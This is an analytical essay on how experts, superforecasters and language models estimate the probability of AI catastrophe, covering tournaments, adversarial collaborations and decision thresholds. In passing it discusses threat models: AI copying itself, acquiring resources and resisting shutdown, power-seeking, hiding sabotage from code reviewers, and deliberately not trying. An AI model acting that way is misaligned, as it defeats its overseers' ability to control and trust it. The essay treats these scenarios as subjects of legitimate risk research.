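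Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters must rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor look at the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned experts and superforecasters in 2022. The middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The written reasons contained a lot of speculation, such as a scenario in which an AI accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing in these reasons that makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

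This matters to Narayanan and Kapoor because they think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify would heavily burden some companies and users. The government would owe them an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as academic work or as a guide for private companies.

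Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. These suspicions are reasonable, but another of their arguments is weaker. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% before an event that then happens, so they say that a forecaster with a range of estimates in mind should report the higher end. Their own footnote is more accurate, since it says that the forecaster will score best on average by reporting the mean of the range. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report about 0.5%. As with the urns of black balls, the mean is the right probability to bet on, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

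### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that a track record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about different events. The true probabilities of these events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of the better score.

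Let ε (epsilon) be G's floor, 0.01. The two methods differ only when the true probability is below ε, which is the case for a fraction ε of events. Even then F's average advantage is tiny, roughly ε with the logarithmic score and ε² with the Brier score. Over all events, ignoring constant factors, it is:

logarithmic score: ε × ε = ε², or 1 in 10,000

Brier score: ε × ε² = ε³, or 1 in a million

Luck has a much larger effect. A single score typically varies by about 0.3, so the average of N scores varies by about 0.3/√N. To detect F's advantage, N must be large enough to make this variation much smaller than the advantage. That takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a hundred million, and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score, or a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic overestimation of such risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

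That claim is too strong. The numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, and nearly all the luck in their scores comes from ordinary events on which their methods agree. If they answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, so the organisers could leave out the rest.

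Checking calibration directly can be even quicker. Suppose G gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events that actually have a one in a million chance. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 questions would be enough to cast serious doubt on her small probabilities.

But hardly anyone has answered 300 questions of that kind, and the test would only reveal a general habit. G might exaggerate the risk of floods and still be right about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is about an accurate election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record is no reason to believe her, however many elections she has called, because skill at forecasting elections probably doesn't carry over to aliens.

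Researchers can at least study how people handle small probabilities by asking about rare events with known rates. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is around one in 50,000.

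Comparisons like these can also greatly change people's answers. Several hundred members of the public gave the institute a median of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100. After seeing eight or ten known small probabilities, the same people gave a median of one in 30 million. When the institute repeated the exercise without the smallest examples, several people chose the lowest number on offer. They may have meant "very unlikely", with no particular figure in mind. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and may be harder to sway, but the institute hadn't tried this with them at the time of the interview.

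### The replies

Supporters of forecasting reply that "negligible" is a forecast too, and that readers will interpret the word in very different ways. An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus argued that estimates are also useful because they change as news arrives. The site's users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. On this view, it doesn't matter that repeating the tournament might produce different numbers, since they could reflect a change in the risk.

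The same reply gives an example of two people with different views of AI risk. One puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, she would raise her estimate to one in 1,000. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe after it alone gives one in 100,000, ten times her total. The mistake shows how hard it is to think about such small probabilities, but it also supports writing them down, because nobody could have found it if she had only said "extremely unlikely".

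The Ukraine example is less persuasive for AI. People could watch Russian troops gather at the border, and within weeks they knew whether the forecast was right. If the median P(doom) rises from 3% to 6%, the risk may have doubled, or the organisers may have recruited a more pessimistic panel.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if forecasts about AI are unreliable, so is the essay's own forecast that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why governments shouldn't also insist on policies that would be good if the risk were high.

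Narayanan and Kapoor answer, in effect, that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. Many people will accept this political principle, but a similar one could apply to the companies. If a company's product might kill people who never agreed to the risk, those people can also demand a justification beyond the company's own controversial belief that the product is safe. The unreliability of the numbers doesn't settle which of these demands a government should put first. It weakens the case for a ban that depends on a 10% risk as much as the case for inaction that depends on a 0.01% risk.

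Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which P(doom) doesn't measure. For climate change, modellers can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions and compare policies with it. There is no such baseline for AI, because companies have to make their systems controllable to some extent to sell them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

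The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 172 questions and 169 participants. About half the participants were superforecasters and half were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether people who were accurate on short-run questions tended to hold particular views about the long run.

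Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of either experts or superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and in the fourth, each team saw the others' conclusions. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage. They wrote more than five million words of explanation and could win prizes for arguments that their teammates found useful.

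The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for questions that went beyond 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other participants will say. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI in a summary written with the institute. In these forecasts, a catastrophe means that over 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

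| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. Their estimates for a catastrophe from any cause were 9% and 20%. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but about a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

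Both groups put the chance of natural dangers such as asteroids ending humanity by 2100 at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't more alarmed about everything. However, Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological risks. That suggests the estimates partly reflect a general view of how fragile civilisation is.

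They may also reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as an extinction risk. Selection may have affected the superforecasters too, since three told Karger they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were real. When the institute asked its 2026 panel about a very similar catastrophe by 2100, the experts' median was 5%, down from 12%, although AI had advanced faster than expected in the meantime. The superforecasters' figure was 2.4%, almost unchanged. The experts were a different set of people, which may explain much of the fall.

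Months of argument changed few minds. In the first stage, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end the figures were 3% and 0.38%, so the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he wouldn't put much weight even on this narrowing of the gap, since other things, including the news, could have caused it.

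The format probably made persuasion harder. Participants argued in written comment threads, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The result shows that intelligent people can read each other's arguments for months, with money at stake, and still differ by a factor of eight, but it doesn't show that the disagreement can't be resolved.

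The groups disagreed less about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both gave the largest share to AI.

### What the first results support

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. None was about a catastrophe, but several concerned the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

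| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The four results aren't independent, because a general acceleration in AI would push up all of them. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3.

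This is good evidence that the superforecasters expected AI to improve too slowly, but it doesn't mean they should raise their estimate of the danger to the experts' level. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, still below the 2% that experts in the same survey gave without that assumption. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what happens after someone builds a very capable AI.

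Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts were further off. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but they were closer to the truth only for AI. These results don't show whether the experts understood AI especially well or whether experts tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field.

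Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score was at the third percentile of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly, or about unlikely events that didn't happen.

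That finding should make people more modest about forecasting skill in general, but it doesn't help them estimate P(doom) any better. The rule that nothing changes gives human extinction a probability of zero every year, including the year it happens, and there is no trend in human extinctions to extend.

The group medians were much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, which is a good reason to prefer the median of many forecasters to one person's opinion on short-run questions. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the extrapolated trends.

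The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about each risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so a reader can't use the accuracy scores to choose between 0.38% and 3%. Karger had expected a muddled result, because people who disagreed strongly about extinction had made similar short-run forecasts. The lack of a correlation doesn't show that both figures are worthless, since 38 questions are a small test and few of them have much to do with losing control of AI.

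### Whether agreement can replace a track record

When nobody can check an answer, reciprocal scoring uses agreement as a substitute, rewarding participants for predicting what others will say. The method relies on the assumptions that participants who work harder will get closer to the truth, and that seeking the truth is the best way to predict what other hard-working participants will say. In one test, on the effects of COVID-19 policies, forecasts made this way were as good as those made under ordinary scoring.

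Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the assumptions hold for AI extinction, where there is little evidence. They also point out that the tournament's medians are now public. A participant in a future tournament who wants to predict everyone else's answer could start from 0.38%. The forecasts might then converge even if no one had learned anything about AI.

In the tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction than the rest. Among AI experts, the top fifth, which was only five people, had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. The superforecasters' advantage at this task came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known.

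Kauk questioned 241 language models in November 2026, and their median P(doom) was 10%. Although the models came from 33 developers, their answers varied only a fifth as much as those of human researchers. Answers from models released after early March 2026 varied even less than those from older models. The most common cause given was loss of control over AI, which appeared in 88% of answers.

If the models were independent judges, their agreement would be impressive. Suppose each one's error is typically 10 percentage points. The average of 241 independent answers would then be off by only about 0.6 points. But if the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, the average would still typically be off by about 7 points, and 241 models would be worth about two independent ones:

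effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 241 / (1 + 240 × 0.5) ≈ 2

Nobody knows the real correlation, because the right answer is unknown. It is probably high, since the models learned from overlapping collections of text and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests that more capable models may be drawing on some knowledge of their own abilities, but he says the results don't establish this. Price is also only a rough guide to capability.

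Language models have a forecasting record on ordinary questions, but it isn't yet good enough to make their 10% estimate persuasive. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still lead individual AI systems on a current leaderboard. It cautions against relying on papers that claim AI has caught up with superforecasters, because they test the systems on questions whose answers are already known, and information about the answers can leak in.

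When people rely on the same evidence, their agreement adds little support for their estimate. A P(doom) that many people hold deserves more trust if they can show that they relied on different evidence.

### The tests that remain

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts' view of the timing. If it doesn't, the ratio will be 0.91/0.99, or 0.92, which is only weak evidence against that view.

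Survival is an even weaker test. If the world reaches 2030 without an AI catastrophe, that will favour the superforecasters' forecast of 0.01% over the experts' 0.35% by a factor of only 1.003. Reaching 2050 without one would favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.04.

Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of milestones like these because forecasters can build a track record on them. But a question precise enough to score may no longer measure what people care about. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined matching human intelligence as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was too weak to matter for policy.

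Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so people can count them. Nuclear engineers, for example, can examine occasions when several safety systems failed and the last one held. Suppose AI companies recorded 20 cases in which a single safeguard prevented a disaster. Such safeguards could still have a 14% chance of failing each time, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all 20 would hold. Someone sceptical of the risk could cite the same 20 cases as proof that safeguards work.

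Someone could also try to imitate the astronomers by extrapolating from small AI incidents. If 100 incidents a year each cost more than $1 million, and incidents ten times as costly are always a tenth as common, one costing over $1 trillion should happen about once in 10,000 years. If they are a fifth as common, it should happen about once in 156 years. A few years of records would show which ratio holds between $1 million and $10 million, but not whether it continues up to $1 trillion. An AI that tried to take control might also have little in common with the systems behind the smaller accidents.

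Researchers can also test single steps in an argument like Carlsmith's. Building a powerful planning system at an affordable cost would settle his first step, but the later steps would still depend on whether such systems seek power and whether people can stop them. A company could test part of its ability to stop them by planting 300 pieces of sabotage in its own code. If its reviewers caught them all, the company could be fairly confident that they miss fewer than 1% of similar attempts. But a more capable system might hide sabotage better than the company's staff can. The company could ask its newest AI to plant the sabotage instead, but it would then need to know that the AI was really trying.

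## Using a model to find what a disagreement turns on

Nobody can check whether 20% or 0.12% is the better estimate of P(doom), but two people who hold those estimates can find out why they differ. For example, one may expect AI to develop more slowly, or be more confident that people could switch it off. They can then look for evidence on that point.

### Comparing two estimates input by input

Two people who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe first need to agree on what counts as one. If one means only extinction and the other also counts a future in which machines govern contented humans, part of their disagreement is about definitions. Once they agree, each enters their own estimates into the same model. They then compare their answers and look for something they could observe that would change the estimates on which they differ most.

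*The Economics of p(doom)* contains a model small enough to show how this works. It has four inputs: the probability that AI outperforms people at every economically valuable task (p₁), that such an AI takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that goals which were right at first go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p₄). The total is:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

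The paper fills this in for nine positions, using invented values that roughly reproduce published totals. The table compares two of them, which the paper calls "Radically Agnostic" and "Nothing Ever Changes".

| Input | Agnostic | Nothing changes | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such an AI arrives | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 24% |
| It takes over | 50% | 10% | 5 | 41% |
| Its goals are wrong, at once or later | 75% | 19% | 3.9 | 35% |
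| Total | 19% | 0.38% | 49 | 100% |

The three ratios multiply to give the ratio between the totals, so their logarithms add up, and the last column divides the gap in proportion to those logarithms. Dividing it in percentage points would be confusing, because the effect of changing one estimate depends on the other estimates in the model. Changing takeover from 50% to 10% in the agnostic's model lowers the total by 15 points, while changing it from 10% to 50% in the other model raises the total by only 1.5.

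These two people should start with takeover. The paper gives two reasons to expect it: competition pushes companies to hand decisions to faster machines, and an AI with almost any goal has reason to seek power. If they split that input into a separate estimate for each reason, they may find that they disagree about only one. They could then check how many decisions companies already delegate, or test whether AI systems seek power.

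People who disagree can also try each other's models. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking someone else's breakdown of the question and entering one's own probabilities. If a forecaster who put the overall risk at 0.1% gets 3% this way, she has to change an input, change her overall estimate, or say what the model leaves out.

Survey data can suggest where to look for the source of a disagreement. Field asked experts to rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. AI safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9 on "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The averages were 3.7 and 3.4 on whether advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The two groups seem to disagree more about whether people could stop AI than about whether it will develop these drives. But only about ten safety researchers answered, most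 of them from one fellowship programme.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an attempt to do this with 22 people in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, where months of argument had changed few minds. The eleven "concerned" participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The peer-reviewed version is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

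The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays that made the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with experts. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then proposed cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of the best four.

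An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Permanent rule by machines counted only if it led to one of these outcomes.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
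| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The first two rows show a slight convergence, but little of it came from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress. The medians also don't show that the two groups' estimates nearly overlapped. The most worried sceptic finished at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%.

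Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' description of the concerned group's position left out the claim that group had started with, that survival requires many things to go right. The omission matters because a forecaster who lists the conditions for survival can get a very different overall probability from one who lists the conditions for catastrophe.

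Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work this century, but the sceptics thought AI would take centuries longer to become the main force in the world. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

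The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Theoretical arguments hadn't persuaded the sceptics, but many would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned participants would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

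The groups also differed on which evidence would inform them most. For the concerned participants it was progress in aligning AI with human aims, and for the sceptics it was new lethal technologies or AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. A decade of excellent alignment research might therefore reassure the concerned participants without much changing the sceptics' views.

These differences stemmed from two starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents when humans came. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

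Readers of the summary disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One suggested that predicting a break with precedent takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same, so the concerned group may not especially like long arguments. Another replied that most long arguments about the future are wrong, whoever makes them. Both points are reasonable, and researchers could test part of the question by checking whether people who trust long arguments forecast other subjects better or worse than people who don't.

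Participants in this kind of project usually don't change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on a survey and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 collaborations, mostly on other subjects, and finds that such projects usually produce a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. All 29 had finished their projects, so the sample leaves out any collaborations that broke down.

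### Why good cruxes are hard to find

Closing more than 5% of a gap is hard for a mathematical reason. A consistent person's present estimate is the average of what she would believe after learning each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If two people agree on how likely the answers are, learning the answer can't be expected to bring them closer together. They need a question on which one expects "yes" and the other expects "no".

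Suppose a woman puts the risk at 20% and sees an 80% chance that testers will find a dangerous ability by 2030. She would move to 24% if they do and 4% if they don't. A man who puts the risk at 0.12% sees only a 10% chance that they will find it, and would move to 0.75% if they do and 0.05% if they don't. The gap between their risk estimates, now 19.9 points, would grow to 23.3 if the testers find the ability and shrink to about 4 if they don't. An observer who averaged their two forecasts would give the finding a 45% chance and expect a gap of 12.6 points. This would be a far better crux than any the participants found, because the two expect different results and either result would surprise one of them.

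A question can also be informative for one person without narrowing the gap between people's estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues compared how informative each question was with an oracle that reveals whether AI will cause the catastrophe. At least half the participants in each group had a question that was 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% could see a 20% chance of good news that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the good news didn't come, her estimate would rise to 29.7%.

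In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find informative questions. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named a plausible event that would greatly change that estimate, and could add further events that would matter if the first happened. The result is a tree in which each branch has its own probability.

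The interviews produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters said how each answer would change their views. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites.

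The popular questions are easy to beat, though. The best of them was worth only 0.28% as much as the oracle, perhaps because people had chosen it for its own interest and not as a clue to something else. The best question from the interviews, worth 6.3%, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. Nobody could answer yes until after the deaths, which is late for a warning. The second-best question, worth 3.6%, is more useful because it concerns earlier trouble, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030.

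Eight people making quick judgements about tiny probabilities can't establish a precise ranking. They were also relatively sceptical about AI risk. The experts were much more worried and put more weight on whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI, so warning signs that one side has chosen may not persuade the other.

### When both sides accept the same evidence

Two people can agree completely about what an observation means and still disagree widely about the risk. Suppose both think the observation is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. The woman who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which become 3 to 4, or about 43%. The man who starts at 0.12% has odds of about 1 to 832, which become 3 to 832, or about 0.36%. Her odds are about 208 times his both before and after the observation.

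The table adds more observations of the same strength, each independent of the others.

| Observations | She believes | He believes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.36% |
| 5 | 98% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 98.6% |

After five observations, the gap between them in percentage points has almost quadrupled, although neither has made a mistake. After ten, both are nearly certain, so enough evidence does bring agreement. But people may not get ten independent warnings of this strength before the catastrophe.

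A reassuring observation, three times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is, would lower her estimate to 7.7% and his to 0.04%. The gap between them would shrink from about 20 percentage points to less than 8, but her odds would still be 208 times his. Anyone who reports that two camps are converging therefore needs to say whether they measured the gap in percentage points or in odds.

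The factor of 208 comes from what the two believed before they saw the shared evidence. They can reduce it only by finding evidence that at least one of them hasn't used, or by persuading each other that one of their starting beliefs was unreasonable. In the adversarial collaboration, debating the starting beliefs would have meant arguing about whether AI is more like earlier technologies or a new species.

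### Rival frameworks that predict the same present

One writer argued in February 2026 that evidence may never remove the influence of people's starting points. He calls a probability "canonical" if every reasonable scientific framework gives about the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it and force astronomers towards one answer. He argues that the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, such as an AI takeover, is not canonical. He assumes ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power, so his argument doesn't depend on people being biased or bad at arithmetic.

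His first reason is that rival theories make the same predictions about the present. For example, one theory might be that AI systems will behave well until they are strong enough to take over, and another that they will behave well forever. Both predict a quiet 2027, so if the year is quiet, the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind. The estimate then depends on which theory seemed more natural to begin with. People usually favour the simpler theory, but which one is simpler depends on the concepts they start from. Someone who thinks in terms of machines pursuing goals can describe a takeover much more briefly than someone who thinks in terms of institutions and incentives.

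He also argues that some evidence moves people in opposite directions. Suppose a new AI system finds thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. One person concludes that the system could break into anything, while another expects engineers to fix the flaws it found. If the first person doubles her odds of catastrophe and the second halves his, the ratio of her odds to his grows from 208 to 832.

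News of this kind can delay agreement for a very long time. Suppose every observation either multiplies or divides the gap by four. If 60% of observations narrow it, closing a gap of 208 to 1 takes about 19 observations on average. If only 51% do, it takes about 190, and at 50% the gap has no tendency to close.

A critic replied with a story about intelligent aliens whose planet has never been hit by a meteor. When they see an object the size of the Moon heading towards them, they can work out that it will kill them, even without a precedent. The critic said AI risk is similar. People who argue about it rely on models of algorithms, economics and politics, and the world is full of evidence that a patient enough reasoner could use to check those models.

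The writer agreed about the aliens, because the aliens know how gravity and collisions work, but he answered that the mechanism is in dispute for AI. He accepted that some frameworks predict parts of the present better than others, but said that successful models are modular. If one side has the better theory of how fast AI improves, the other can adopt it and keep its own view about whether AI will turn on people. Once both sides have adopted each other's better theories, ordinary data can no longer show which side is right.

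The 2022 tournament partly supports him, because superforecasters still gave extinction a low probability when the organisers asked them to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. A sceptic can evidently accept faster AI progress without thinking the danger is much greater.

But his conclusion holds only if the rival frameworks make the same predictions about everything observable before a catastrophe, and he hasn't shown that they do. The participants in the adversarial collaboration found a question that they expected to narrow the gap by 5%, which is small but not zero. Anyone who borrows the other side's better theory also loses support for a view of the danger that depended on the worse one. The argument is best read as a warning that evidence about AI catastrophe may distinguish between the rival views only slowly. That is a good reason to distrust a precise P(doom), but not to treat all figures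 as equally good. The writer himself says that the frameworks limit how far apart the estimates can be.

His remedy resembles the search for cruxes. He proposes that rivals agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources on its own, and on which way each would update if it happened. Agreeing on the direction of the updates is essential, as the example of the security flaws shows.

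Existential risk is often defined as the risk of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He makes a separate argument that no finite stretch of history can establish that a loss is permanent, since recovery might come a year later. Any program that has to classify simulated futures after a limited time will therefore get some of them wrong, which he connects with Turing's halting problem. This difficulty comes from the word "permanent", and a modeller can avoid it by choosing an outcome that someone could check, such as fewer than 5,000 people being alive at some point before 2100. Rival frameworks would still be a problem.

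### When the gap matters for a decision

Two people's estimates of the probability of a catastrophe can differ by a factor of 167, and they may still want the same policy. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

Suppose a safety test costs $1 billion and would prevent one in ten AI catastrophes, and society values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion. The test is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.01%, so someone who estimates that probability at 0.12% and someone who estimates it at 20% should both buy it. If the test cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 1%, and they would disagree about whether to buy it.

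*The Economics of p(doom)* calculates a threshold for a much bigger choice. A planner acting for society can keep an economy that grows by 1.75% a year, or accept an AI takeover that either kills everyone at once or raises growth to 30% a year forever. If W₀ is total future well-being without the takeover and W₁ is total future well-being after a successful one, the highest risk the planner will accept is:

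highest acceptable risk = 1 − W₀ / W₁

The answer depends mainly on θ (theta), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and when it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The table uses a discount rate of 3% a year for future well-being. Its last two columns show what the planner would do at each estimate of the risk.

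| θ | Highest acceptable risk | If the risk is 0.12% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | Accept | Accept |
| 1 | 45% | Accept | Accept |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | Accept | Refuse |
| 2 | 0.001% | Refuse | Refuse |

The gap between 0.12% and 20% affects the choice in only one of the four rows. Two people who disagree about whether to go ahead may therefore be disagreeing about θ, which is partly a question of values, and no discovery about AI would settle that. The paper favors a θ above 1 because most studies of how individuals treat ordinary risks suggest it, but warns that nobody knows whether such figures apply to human extinction.

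The thresholds are also model outputs, so they need the same scrutiny as a P(doom). They depend partly on the ratio of what people consume today to the minimum they need to survive. Working backwards from the published results gives a ratio of about 47,000. If it were 50, the highest acceptable risk would be about 9% for a θ of 1.5 and about 1% for a θ of 2, and the two people would then disagree in the last row as well.

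### Choosing without agreed odds

If someone can't settle on one probability, a range may be enough. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains two measures using a die that you know has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, which counts only the side you're sure of, and the "plausibility" is 4/6, which also counts the three possible ones. A bet that needs a chance above 10% is worth taking at either figure, but if it needs a 50% chance, you can't tell whether to take it until you have seen more of the die.

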